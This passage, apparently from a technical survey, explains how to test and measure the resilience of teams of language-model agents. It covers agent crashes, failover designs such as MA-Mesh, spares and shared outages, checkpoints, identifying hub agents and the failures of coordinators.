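*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, from December 2025, applies the score to groups of people and groups of agents that ran GPT-4. Both played a game in which players pick apples from six trees. Apples grow back faster when more remain, and a tree disappears for good when someone takes its last apple. Each player gains by picking quickly, but the group loses if everyone does.

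A bot that picked too many apples was present throughout. The researchers also removed apples at random, one, two or three times per game, with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for each apple. This gave nine scenarios. They always left a tree's last apple. Half the groups could communicate, the people by short voice messages and the agents by texts of up to 50 words. The four indicators were the number of apples, the number of trees, equality between players and how often each player got to eat.

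The human groups scored higher than the language-model groups across the scenarios. Communication helped people only modestly, because they already did well without it. It helped the language models more, raising their scores at every level of disruption, but they stayed below the human groups and still did badly when shocks were both frequent and severe. The language-model groups tended to use up all the apples by the end of a game, so the researchers ran a longer version, with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth, only with people. The human groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios, even though apples averaged only about a quarter of the trees' capacity. As with R, the absolute level cannot be determined from the score alone.

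The choice of baseline affects how to read the gap between people and models. The original method compares each group with its own undisturbed behaviour, so a group that strips the trees anyway has little left to lose and can look resilient. To avoid this, the 2025 study compares every group with one shared baseline, the median of the four conditions' typical undisturbed levels. But the score then also reflects ordinary skill, because a group that manages the trees better without shocks will score higher under them too, even if it loses just as much. The separate indicators fit this reading, since people and models had similar equality and access to food but differed in how many apples and trees they left.

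The order of the scenarios also matters, because every group played them from mildest to harshest and could learn along the way. The language-model agents answered reflection questions after each scenario and kept the resulting memories. For agent teams at work, the main limitation is that the shocks hit a shared resource, and no player crashed, left or received a new model. The study is evidence about how groups running GPT-4, a model from 2023, manage a shared resource, but not about how a team copes with losing a member.

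### Four ways to get a misleadingly good score

**Scores near the ceiling.** If a team's success rate falls from 99% to 97%, its retained performance is 0.98, but it fails three times as often. When scores are this high, changes are easier to see in the failure rate than in the success rate. A tester can also use harder tasks or make the disturbance worse until the team fails. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* defines stress capacity as the most severe stress at which a system still meets its minimum requirements. The ten robot methods had stress capacities from 0.21 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the compliance team, the equivalent would be the number of agents it can lose before its reports miss the pass mark.

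A careless average of recovery times can leave out runs that never recover, because they have no recovery time. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) defines recovery time as the time from a tool's failure until the agent works correctly again. In its comparison of three designs, agents that used a language model to decide each step of a recovery took 1 to 2.5 seconds per failure. Another design never recovered from some unexpected combinations of failures. The paper calls its recovery time in those cases "effectively infinite", because the system silently skipped steps and carried on to the end.

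Suppose one team recovers after two reports in 60 of 100 runs and never recovers in the other 40, while another team always recovers after four. Averaging only the recovered runs makes the unreliable team look twice as fast. If the test lasts ten reports and each unrecovered run counts as at least ten, the unreliable team's average rises to at least 5.2 reports, which is slower than the other team's four. Reporting the share of runs that recovered by a fixed deadline, followed by the median recovery time over all runs, is clearer still. The median is defined as long as more than half of the runs recover.

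The share should also be calculated only over runs in which something went wrong. Lassiter and Bent list a measure called multi-step task resilience, which instead divides the number of tasks with a successful recovery by the number of all multi-step tasks. On that measure, an agent that makes errors in 10 of 100 tasks and recovers every time scores 10%, one that makes errors in 50 and recovers in 30 scores 30%, and one that never makes an error scores zero. Dividing by the runs in which something went wrong gives the first two agents 100% and 60%, which is a much better guide to how well they recover.

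**AI judges.** Many testers ask a language model to grade the work, because people are slow and expensive. The judge's mistakes can make a loss look smaller than it is. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct findings and 20% of wrong ones, and a crash reduces the true share of correct findings from 90% to 50%. The judge would accept 87.5% of findings before the crash and 57.5% after it, a fall of 30 points instead of 40. The error could be larger if the crash leads the team to write findings that sound plausible but have no record behind them. The stability results in the household-robot study depend partly on a language model's ratings. Where possible, a program should check facts such as whether a cited record exists. People should grade a sample of both disturbed and undisturbed work without knowing which is which.

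**Extra work and delay.** A team can protect its score by working longer. Among the household robots, the methods Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded in 56.3% and 55.8% of tasks, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 57.3 and CoPAL's was 11.9. Recovery cost combines extra planning, extra movement and lost progress, relative to what is normal at that stage and to how much work remains. It does not measure total work. CoPAL used more simulated steps than Reflexion, about 4,850 against 4,390, despite its lower recovery cost. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost, 6.5, but succeeded in only 38.5% of tasks. Recovery cost is also undefined for runs in which the robot never returns to acceptable work.

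Cost per successful task is easier to interpret. If a team spends $2 per task and succeeds 90% of the time, each success costs $2.22. If a disturbance raises spending to $3 and lowers success to 75%, each success costs $4. Retained performance is 0.83, but the cost per success has risen by 80%. Small costs can also add up over many recoveries. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* estimates that a company running 10,000 tasks a day, with a tool failing in 5% of them, would pay for about 2,000 extra model calls a day to recover.

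### What to report for each disturbance

Five results cover most of what a reader needs, whatever the disturbance:

- the disturbed and undisturbed scores over a fixed window, with margins of error, and the retained performance that follows from them
- the deepest drop
- the share of disturbed runs that recovered by a fixed deadline, and the median recovery time over all of those runs
- the remaining shortfall at the end of the window
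- the extra time and the cost per successful task

A report need not list total loss separately, because readers can calculate it from the scores. Each kind of disturbance also needs a suitable comparison and one or two results specific to it.

| Disturbance | Compare with | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of an ordinary agent | the full team, and a team that was one agent smaller from the outset | the average and the worst removal, naming the agent |
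| Removal of the coordinator or another hub | the full team, and the removal of an ordinary agent at the same point | the share of runs that still deliver a final result |
| Faulty agent | the same team without errors | accuracy at each error rate, including zero |
| Model substitution | the same agent restarted with its old model | the score on the first task after the change and on later ones |
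| Priority shift | a team that had the new rules from the start | work done under the old rules, separating agents that knew of the change from those that did not, and any breach of rules still in force |

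## Removing a random agent

Suppose the records agent in the compliance team crashes halfway through the company's incident log. The team loses the agent's skill, meaning the instructions, tools and logins that no other member had. It also loses the agent's private memory, such as the discovery that two incident numbers refer to the same breach, and its unfinished work on the log. Meanwhile, the agent that compares records with rules keeps waiting for input that will not come. A replacement with the same instructions, tools and logins restores the skill almost at once, but it recovers the memory and unfinished work only if the first agent saved them.

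### Spares and shared outages

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* lists redundancy, or adding spares, among the ways to make agent teams tolerate faults. Suppose a team needs all five of its roles, and each agent has a 0.2 chance of failing during the job, independently of the others. Without spares, all five agents survive with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With one spare per role, the team loses a role only if both of its agents fail, which has a probability of 0.2² = 0.04. All five roles then survive with a probability of 0.96⁵, or about 82%. A second spare per role would raise this to about 96%.

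These figures assume that the team notices every failure and switches to the spare. If it notices only a quarter of them, each role survives with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.84, and all five survive 42% of the time. The spares then raise the chance that all five survive by nine percentage points instead of 49.

Spares also don't help when one outage disables every agent. If the entire 0.2 chance of failure comes from a single cause, such as the model's supplier going offline, the team survives 80% of the time with or without spares. Real teams probably face both kinds of failure. Adding a 10% chance of a shared outage to the independent failures lowers the survival rate with one spare per role from about 82% to about 73%, and no number of spares can raise that rate above 90%.

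Extra agents can even cause the outage. Suppliers limit how many requests a customer can send per minute, and all of a customer's agents may share that limit. *HiveMind* (2026) tested this with a simulated model service, in which an agent stopped for good at the first error it could not recover from. Five agents running at once all finished. With ten or more, between 72% and 100% failed, depending on the scenario. A scheduler that made the agents take turns cut the failure rate to between 0% and 18%, although the work took longer. The threshold depends on the supplier's limit, but a team with five roles and a running spare for each also has ten agents, so it would be safer to start a spare only when the team needs it.

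Losses in real use often come from outside the agents. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) reports on a team that ran GPT-5, a model from 2025, and answered 1,266 difficult research questions by searching the live web. During the run, 634 tasks given to helper agents failed. Suppliers or infrastructure caused about 91% of the failures, and the agents themselves caused only 5%. A single error message, saying that a gateway could not log in to the services behind it, accounted for 56.6% of the failures. Many of these failures probably had a common cause. If so, a spare behind the same gateway would have failed too.

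The team answered 64.1% of questions correctly when at least one task had failed, compared with 81.6% when every task had finished. The failures may not explain all of the 17.5-point gap, because harder questions probably need more tasks and so have more chances of a failure. Isolating the effect of losing an agent requires a controlled test that terminates agents on purpose.

### Terminating agents at random

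Lee and colleagues removed random agents in the MA-Mesh experiment, mentioned earlier for its results on detection. Their software terminated each agent with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, and ensured that every run lost at least one. A terminated agent stopped at once and returned nothing, while the others carried on. If the software redrew any run with no losses, a team of five would lose about 1.8 agents per run on average. The agents in the main experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, and the researchers ran three trials of each benchmark.

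The tasks were 21 programs with a graphical interface, 20 web applications, the GAIA questions and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. For the programs and web applications, the score is the average share of automated tests passed, so 70% does not mean that 70% of the programs worked.

| Task | Team | Undisturbed (%) | With terminations (%) | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
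| Interface programs | MetaGPT | 70.5 | 7.4 | 0.10 |
| | MetaGPT with error checkers | 68.1 | 4.5 | 0.07 |
| | RTADev | 66.3 | 21.9 | 0.33 |
| | AgentVerse | 66.5 | 32.9 | 0.49 |
| | EvoMAC | 72.8 | 48.0 | 0.66 |
| | MA-Mesh | 75.3 | 71.1 | 0.94 |
| Web applications | MetaGPT | 42.1 | 4.8 | 0.11 |
| | EvoMAC | 41.3 | 20.5 | 0.49 |
| | MA-Mesh | 59.7 | 54.0 | 0.90 |
| GAIA | Debate | 32.3 | 13.1 | 0.41 |
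| | MA-Mesh | 32.7 | 29.9 | 0.91 |
| Science questions | Debate | 66.5 | 26.8 | 0.40 |
| | MA-Mesh | 67.7 | 61.9 | 0.91 |

Since every run lost at least one agent, a team that needed all of its members would have scored zero. MetaGPT scored close to zero. Its product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester each depend on earlier work. Adding agents that look for mistakes in the others' output did not help, presumably because a removed agent leaves no output to check.

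EvoMAC kept about two thirds of its performance on interface programs even though it has no mechanism for detecting lost agents. It divides the program among several programming agents, tests the result and revises the team's instructions and workflow when parts are missing or wrong, so it probably treated some of the lost work as a bug and redid it. AgentVerse, which can recruit a new set of agents when an evaluator rejects the result, kept about half of its performance.

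MA-Mesh also designs its own workflow for most tasks, which could partly explain its lead over the other teams. Lee and colleagues made a better comparison by adding MA-Mesh's protection to MetaGPT and RTADev, two teams that work through fixed stages, without changing their workflows. On interface programs with terminations, the protection raised MetaGPT's score from 7.4% to 66.9% and RTADev's from 21.9% to 62.1%.

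Three trials are enough to show differences this large, but not small ones. EvoMAC's score of 48.0% varied by about 11 points between trials. In a further test, MA-Mesh scored 66% when the software terminated 20% of agents and 68% when it terminated 60%, a difference too small to show that losing more agents helps.

### Failover step by step

MA-Mesh gives each agent a proxy, a companion program that all of the agent's messages pass through. Failover then works as follows:

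1. The proxy sends the request to its agent and starts a clock. If no answer arrives within the time limit, the proxy asks for a replacement immediately.
2. If an answer does arrive, the proxies of other agents use a language model to review it against the needs of their own roles. In the compliance team, the proxy of the agent that compares records with rules might check that every incident has a date. If no other agent has the job of reviewing the answer, the agent's own proxy does it.
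3. The proxy returns a rejected answer to the agent with comments, and the agent tries again. If it keeps failing the review, the proxy asks for a replacement.
4. A separate "meta-agent", which does no work on the task itself, creates a new agent with a rewritten role description. The new agent receives the original request and goes through the same checks.
5. When the team reaches its limit on replacements, it continues with the last answer it has.

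Lee and colleagues tested different time limits and numbers of replacements on web applications, with terminations, garbled instructions and garbled outputs all present. The score was 43.7% with a time limit of 100 seconds, 52.7% with 200 seconds and 50.4% with 300 seconds. The shortest limit probably lowered the score by replacing agents that were slow but would have finished. Allowing two replacements instead of one raised the score by less than a percentage point and the cost by about two thirds.

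MA-Mesh also replaces some agents that have not stopped. Its published detection scores on GAIA imply that about four in ten of the agents it flagged were still running. Some of them may have been doing poor work, so these replacements were not necessarily mistakes, but each one takes time and money.

The software that terminated agents in the test probably spared most or all of the replacements. The main results appear to use a limit of one replacement. If the software had terminated replacements at the same rate as the original agents, then at a termination rate of 60% a role would be lost with a probability of 0.6² = 0.36. A team of five would keep all its roles only 11% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 68%. In a real outage, whatever stopped the first agent may also stop its replacement.

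### How much a plain restart achieves

To see which parts of MA-Mesh matter, Lee and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the web-application test.

| Version | Undisturbed (%) | With terminations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full MA-Mesh | 59.7 | 54.0 |
| Without peer review | 49.9 | 52.3 |
| Without replacement | 52.5 | 3.5 |
| Without either | 46.1 | 0.0 |

Peer review improves the work when nothing goes wrong, but it contributes little after a crash, when the team recovers mainly by replacing the lost agent. The version without replacement detected every terminated agent but scored only 3.5%, so detecting a loss helps little unless the team can act on it. On the science questions, which MA-Mesh often handles through debate, the version with neither peer review nor replacement fell only from 58.6% to 50.0%. Several agents worked on the same question, so the team could often lose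 one and still have an answer.

The researchers also tried a much simpler method, restarting the terminated agent in the same role. This scored 46.0% on web applications, compared with 54.0% for MA-Mesh, and 68.0% on interface programs, compared with 71.1%. The 46.0% almost matches the score of the version without peer review or replacement when no agents were terminated. If the restarted team was otherwise the same as that version, restarting the agent recovered nearly all of the loss from termination. MA-Mesh's eight-point lead over the restarted team is smaller than its lead without terminations, and may come mostly from better work in general.

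Rewriting an agent's role helps when its instructions cause the failure. Lee and colleagues added text to the prompts that made agents repeat themselves until they ran out of time. An agent restarted with the same prompt fails in the same way. On web applications, the restarted team scored 13.4%, while MA-Mesh scored 57.5%.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compares recovery methods on 100 tasks with failing tools, outdated information and similar problems. With only one recovery attempt, a system that chose its response according to the type of failure succeeded in 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for repeating the failed step and 88.2% for planning the whole task again. These results also support matching the remedy to the cause, but the main experiment used simulated tools and terminated no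 agents, so they provide little evidence about how to handle a crash. After a crash, a team could first restart the agent unchanged and rewrite its role only if it fails again in the same way.

### What protection costs, and what protects the protector

MA-Mesh's protection cost $0.055 per task on top of $0.114 for the agents, an increase of almost half. It also took 0.77 minutes of an average run of 4.53 minutes. Lee and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal because the total cost is slightly below RTADev's $0.180. But RTADev is a different team that works differently, and a company deciding whether to protect its own team needs to know how much protection would raise that team's cost.

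Lee and colleagues' design assumes that the proxies and the meta-agent stay available, and leaves their failures to the underlying infrastructure. This is reasonable if that infrastructure can restart them. Otherwise the meta-agent becomes another shared point of failure. In the earlier example, one spare per role gave the team an 82% chance of keeping all five roles. If the program that activates the spares also has a 0.2 chance of being down for the whole job, that chance drops to 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.33, or about 72%.

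The network faults in the cloud trial by Lee and colleagues also affected calls to the language model, which made the trial more like a real outage than a clean termination is. MA-Mesh scored between 56% and 61%, compared with 32% to 39% for an unprotected debate. But the trial selected each agent's container independently with 20% probability, so it did not cover an outage that hits the whole team.

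### Other tests that remove agents

Most published tests leave the agents running. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' overview of fault testing lists tools that alter a model's responses, corrupt messages or make other software fail. Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tool that can disturb messages, model calls and tool calls, and they describe coordination faults as work in progress. ProtocolBench did crash agents, but its scores mainly reflect whether messages got through.

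*Waggle* (2026), a study of large groups of agents that coordinate without a leader, tested the effect of temporary absence. After the group had settled on a conclusion, the researchers introduced evidence against it. At the same moment, they suspended a random 10% of the active agents for two update intervals and discarded any messages sent to them. The quality of the group's work was 92.5% of that in a reference run without delays or losses. The group reached a valid new conclusion in 32 of 40 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 65% to 90%. The suspended agents returned with their private memory intact, so the test resembles a brief loss of connection more than a crash. The paper notes that the test does not establish robustness to a permanent loss of information.

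Jamshidi (2026) found a much smaller effect with *SGTO-MAS*, a method for choosing which agents should work on a request. Removing an agent lowered performance by only 2.5%. However, the method's scoring combines trust, agreement, risk and cost, and several of these are averages over the selected agents. Such an average may change little when one agent is removed, even if no other agent can do its job. The result is therefore weak evidence that a team would still complete its task after losing an agent.

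*AgentDropout* (2025) removes agents to save money. It learns which agents and connections a team can do without, and choosing them at random led to worse results. This does not test resilience, because the removals are planned before the team starts work. It does show that random removal mixes agents the team can spare with agents it needs.

### Restoring the work as well as the role

In MA-Mesh, a replacement agent gets only the original request. Lee and colleagues reset the earlier agent's state so that its errors do not pass to the successor. Failover therefore restores the role, but the new agent has to redo the work.

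This is acceptable when the work is short. Suppose crashes strike at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and an agent that crashes starts again from the beginning. If a job needs T hours without interruption, the expected time to finish it is

E = (e^(λT) − 1) ÷ λ

With one crash every ten hours on average, λ is 0.1. A job of five minutes, about as long as a MA-Mesh run, takes only about a second longer than it would without crashes. A job of ten hours takes 17 hours on average, and one of 30 hours takes 191. If the agent saves its progress every hour, it never loses more than an hour's work, and the 30-hour job takes less than 32 hours. The formula ignores the time needed to save and restart, but including it would not change the conclusion that runs of a few minutes are very weak evidence of whether failover without saved work would be adequate for a job that lasts days.

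Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this problem in the company's hosted service for long-running agents. Anthropic at first kept the control loop, the working files and the session record in one container, an isolated software environment, so the session was lost if the container failed. The company then moved the record outside the container, into a log to which the system only adds events. If the program running the control loop crashes now, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. In the notation introduced at the start, the agent restarts from h(t) instead of h(0).

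The working files need separate protection. When a container fails under the new design, the model receives an error message and can request a new container, which the system sets up from a standard recipe. Files that existed only in the old container are presumably lost, although the log still shows what the agent did to produce them.

A team can also be designed from the outset so that any agent can be replaced. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, that wrote a 100,000-line program in two weeks over almost 2,000 sessions. Each session began in a fresh container with no memory of earlier ones and could have lasted no more than about 2.7 hours on average. The agents kept progress files, noted failed approaches when they were stuck, and uploaded finished changes to a shared Git repository (a store that keeps every version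 of the files). Replacing an agent was therefore routine. If an agent crashed, the team would lose any work it had not yet uploaded, and its successor would need time to get oriented. Carlini says this time was significant on large projects.

One of these agents accidentally stopped itself with a command that also shut down the loop meant to restart it. A restart program should therefore run somewhere the agent cannot reach.

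Carlini's agents claimed a task by writing a lock file, which they removed when they finished. If an agent crashes before removing the file, other agents may avoid the task indefinitely. Distributed systems commonly solve this with locks that expire unless the holder renews them. As with the time limit in failover, a short expiry time lets two agents work on the same task, and a long one leaves a crashed agent's task idle.

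After memory problems with 100 agents on one machine, Martin and his colleagues on the Fermat proof gave each agent its own lightweight virtual machine and scaled up to 1,000. One agent could then no longer exhaust the memory of all the others. The agents' records were in the common database and their proofs in a shared Git repository, so neither depended on any one agent's machine. However, all the agents still depended on one gateway, which handled every request to the model, the database and the repository. Their demonstration did not test removing agents, so it provides no recovery rate.

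### Where saved progress falls short

Software for building agent teams usually saves progress as checkpoints, which are snapshots of the team's state. How much work a crash destroys depends on when the software saves them. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how two widely used frameworks do this. LangGraph can save a checkpoint after each round of steps, and when it resumes, it repeats everything after it, including calls to models and tools. CrewAI saves which tasks the team has completed and does not repeat them. If the records agent's whole job counts as one task, a crash near the end could still destroy most of its work.

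Repeating a step can also repeat an action in the outside world, as with the invoice that a restarted agent would pay twice. Ordinary software often guards against duplicates by recognising a repeated request. *ACRFence* (2026) found that this protection can fail with language models, because a restored agent does not issue exactly the same request as before. A payment system may then treat the second request as new. The team should check whether the payment went through before trying again.

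Saved work can also contain the mistake that ruined the job. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of agent teams, with AI tools helping to label the errors. Most errors entered early, often as wrong decisions or invented facts about the state of the task. The teams detected a problem in about a third of the runs, but their response never removed the faulty state. The paper concludes that local checkpoints would have helped in few of these cases. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often checkpoints rescue a team after a crash. The findings still suggest that when the records agent restarts, it should compare its saved notes with the incident log before it builds on them.

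## Finding and removing a hub agent

Lee and colleagues terminated randomly chosen agents, and such a test can miss the one agent that the team cannot do without. Around 2000, network scientists compared random failures with the deliberate removal of a network's best-connected points.

### Random loss and targeted loss

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, simulated two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, all nodes had roughly the same number of links. The second was scale-free, meaning that most nodes had only a few links and a few had very many. They removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes. In the scale-free network, losing 5% of the nodes at random left this distance unchanged, but losing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the first network, removing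 the most-linked nodes had almost the same effect as removing nodes at random.

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, calculated how many random losses a large network can take before it breaks into small pieces. Let k be the number of links a node has, and let κ be the average of k² divided by the average of k. A randomly wired network holds together as long as κ is above 2, and the share of nodes that must fail at random to break it is

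p = 1 − 1 ÷ (κ − 1)

If every node has four links, κ is 16 ÷ 4 = 4, and the network breaks up when about 67% of its nodes have failed. If the average is still four links, but 99% of the nodes have two links each and the other 1% have 202 each, the average of k² rises to 412, κ to 103 and the threshold to 99%. Cohen and his colleagues also found a threshold above 99% for the Internet.

The same group's *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* shows that these hubs are a weakness if someone removes them on purpose. Removing a hub also removes every link to it. In the invented network, the hubs are 1% of the nodes but have half of all link ends, so removing them leaves the other nodes with about one link each. κ falls to about 1.5 and the network breaks up, even though it could survive the random loss of 98% of its nodes.

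These results apply only loosely to agent teams. The formula assumes a very large network with random wiring, while a team may have five members and a designer who chose every link. The calculations also test only whether a path exists between nodes, and a team can stay fully connected but still be unable to finish its report. Albert and Barabási say in their later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, that they consider only the structural side of robustness, although the behaviour of a working system almost always matters too.

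### Five agents in a star, a ring and a complete graph

Two standard measures of an agent's position are degree, the number of links it has, and betweenness, the number of pairs of other agents whose shortest route passes through it. If a pair has several equally short routes, each counts as a fraction. The table treats every link as two-way.

| Pattern | Agent | Degree | Betweenness | Largest connected group after its removal |
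|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | the centre | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Star | any other | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ring | any | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Complete graph | any | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Removing the star's centre cuts the other four agents off from one another, while removing any of those four leaves the rest connected. A tester who removes one agent at random has a one in five chance of picking the centre. Losing one agent turns the ring into a line of four, which is still connected, but a second random loss has a 50% chance of splitting it. In the complete graph, every agent is linked directly to every other, so the survivors stay connected however many are lost.

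Each agent in the complete graph has as many links as the centre of the star, but none is a hub. A high degree is therefore weak evidence of a hub unless the other agents have much lower degrees. Betweenness distinguishes the star's centre from these agents because no message in the complete graph needs an intermediary.

### Why links can point to the wrong agent

Both measures count routes without accounting for what agents send along them. Suppose one member of the compliance team sends everyone an hourly progress notice, while the records agent reports only to the coordinator but has the only login to the incident database. Losing the records agent would harm the team far more, even though the first agent has more links.

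A central agent can harm its team's performance. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) describes a test in which a coordinator read the team's answers after each round and wrote free-form advice to every member. The coordinator made no difference on questions that needed no coordination. Where the team could not recover from its errors, the advice made the results worse, so removing this hub might have raised the score.

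The links between agents affect what spreads through a group. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) examines how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention the others have settled on. It took no more stubborn agents at hubs than at random positions, and at least as many at poorly connected positions as at either of those. The experiment placed stubborn agents at hubs but removed none, so it is evidence about a hub agent's influence over the others, not about how much they depend on it.

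A tester who uses links to find a hub agent has to decide which links to count. In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They linked each of about 40,000 accounts to those whose posts it had commented on, then deleted accounts from the data. The table shows how much of the largest connected group remained.

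| Accounts deleted | At random | Those with comments from the most accounts | Those that commented on the most accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Deleting the 1% of accounts that commented most widely removed a quarter of the group, while deleting the 1% that attracted the most commenters did almost no damage. A tester who counted only incoming links would have missed the accounts that keep the network connected.

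Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, deleted the most active 10% of agents from a larger set of Moltbook data. Among replies to negative messages, the share that were also negative fell from 29.7% to 23.5%. Both studies only recalculated results from existing data, so the other agents' comments stayed the same. If the busiest agents had disappeared from the running network, the others would have seen different posts and might have replied differently or become more active. Ben chaabane and colleagues caution that their counterfactual tests are not real-world interventions. Moltbook also has no common task, so neither study can show how much work a team would lose.

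### Removing each agent in turn

The worst-case measure described earlier comes from removing each agent in turn. An agent's leave-one-out loss is the drop in the team's score when that agent is missing. It measures the agent's functional importance, whatever its position in the graph.

Leave-one-out tests miss the contributions of agents that can replace each other. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of three agents with the same perfect answer. The team still scores 14 when any one of them is removed, so each appears to contribute nothing, but the team would score zero if all three were removed.

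The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit, avoids this. Each agent's share is the average amount it adds to the score when it joins the team, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time. In the example with three identical agents, each gets a third of 14.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a team has one coordinator and two interchangeable writers, A and B. The team scores 80 if it has the coordinator and at least one writer, and zero otherwise.

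| Order of joining | Coordinator adds | Writer A adds | Writer B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, A, B | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Coordinator, B, A | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| A, coordinator, B | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| B, coordinator, A | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, coordinator | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, coordinator | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value (average) | 53.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Leave-one-out loss | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to the team's score of 80, so they are suitable for dividing credit. The leave-one-out loss is more useful for predicting the effect of a crash. The team loses nothing if one writer crashes, but it loses 80 points if the coordinator crashes, which is more than the coordinator's Shapley value of 53.3. The writers' Shapley values are still useful because they show that losing one writer is harmless only if the other is still working. Removing agents in pairs would show this directly, and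 a team of 20 has only 190 pairs.

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires the score of every possible group of agents. There are 32 groups for five agents, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for 20. At 40 runs per group, a team of ten would take 40,960 runs, while a leave-one-out test with the full team as its baseline would take 440. Testers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of joining orders, but the margins of error are wider.

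A further difficulty is that a team may not run at all without its coordinator (*Agents that Matter*, 2026). Researchers have tried to get round this by simulating the missing agent, giving it a different model, or testing only groups that the team's structure allows, but these methods can give different results. Actual removal assigns most of the credit to roles that the structure cannot do without, and asking a language model to judge what would happen without an agent does not reproduce that result. Testers should therefore actually remove an agent to learn how its crash would affect the team.

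Shapley values can also reveal work that a simple count would miss. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a team whose members propose strategies, judge each other's proposals and share a memory. The largest model contributed partly by judging, even when the team saved money by giving the task to a smaller model. Adding the shared memory lowered the largest model's Shapley value, presumably because the smaller agents could then reuse what the team had learned.

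### What the others depend on

What the other agents need from a hub matters for a test, because each kind of hub is most vulnerable at a different time.

| The hub provides | Example in the compliance team | When a crash probably does most damage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | an agent that passes on every result | while the others still need each other's results |
| Plans | the coordinator that divides the work | before it has handed out the tasks |
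| Stored state | an agent that alone knows which checks are finished | late in the job, when it has most to lose |
| The final answer | the agent that assembles and submits the report | just before it submits |

In the version of the compliance team with a coordinator, one agent does nearly all of this. A tester can find out which function matters most by crashing the coordinator at three points: before it assigns the tasks, while the others are working and after they have all reported back. If only the first crash ruins the report, the team needs a spare planner more than a spare editor. An agent can also become a hub during the job, for example if it is the only one told about a new goal.

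A shared record can help agents more than messages do. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) tested pairs of agents on computing tasks and removed one feature at a time. With a shared record of results and current work, pairs running GPT-6 Astra were 1.54 times as fast as a single agent, and pairs running Claude Opus 5.5 were 2.02 times as fast. When the agents had to send each other messages instead, the figures fell to 1.09 and 1.03. When they kept the record but could not see what their partner was working on, they were slower than a single agent, at 0.87 and 0.82 times its speed. Accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. The features were missing from the start, so the results show how much the record helps in normal work, not what happens if a team suddenly loses it.

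### Evidence on coordinators that fail

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the failures of four teams whose coordinator (or "orchestrator") ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The teams did research, wrote code, browsed the web and answered questions from stored documents. People labelled each failure as either an error in planning or assigning work, which they blamed on the coordinator, or an error in using tools, which they blamed on the other agents. They attributed 67.7% of failures to the coordinator on average, and 79.0% in the team that searched stored documents. The coordinator often lost track of the task and then repeated steps or stopped too early.

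The figure does not measure how much a team would lose if its coordinator crashed. A coordinator makes a decision at almost every step, so it has more chances to make a mistake. Zhu and colleagues also note that it absorbs some of the other agents' errors and so works under more pressure, which partly explains why it seems to fail more often.

A second experiment in the paper comes closer to measuring the coordinator's importance. The researchers kept seven working agents on GPT-4 and GPT-4o and tried different models as coordinator on 679 tasks. The team succeeded in 44% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro as coordinator and 7% with DeepSeek-R1. The choice of coordinator mattered, but the researchers did not vary the other agents in the same way, so the results cannot show that the coordinator mattered more than they did.

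OrchestraBench, the calculation test described earlier, is relevant to coordinators that stay in the team but make mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that their single agent always recovered from a failed tool by calculating by hand, but never recovered when its context contained false information, when it received conflicting results or when it had to act too early. Trying again repeated the error. These three faults spoiled every later step in chains of three to seven steps, although this is partly inevitable when each calculation uses the previous result. Similarly, a replacement coordinator that inherits a corrupted plan may carry on with it.

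Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *PANDA*, crashed agents while teams answered questions that each required information from two Wikipedia pages. Each team had ten working agents running GPT-5.4 mini. Every step had a 50% chance of a crash, and every task had at least one. Three existing systems finished none of the tasks, while PANDA, the paper's own system, finished all of them by replacing the lost agents. A task counted as finished if the team gave any answer, right or wrong. The version of PANDA with a coordinator scored 72 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 74 in a separate test without crashes. But the results do not separate coordinator crashes from other crashes, so they cannot show how well the team survives losing its coordinator.

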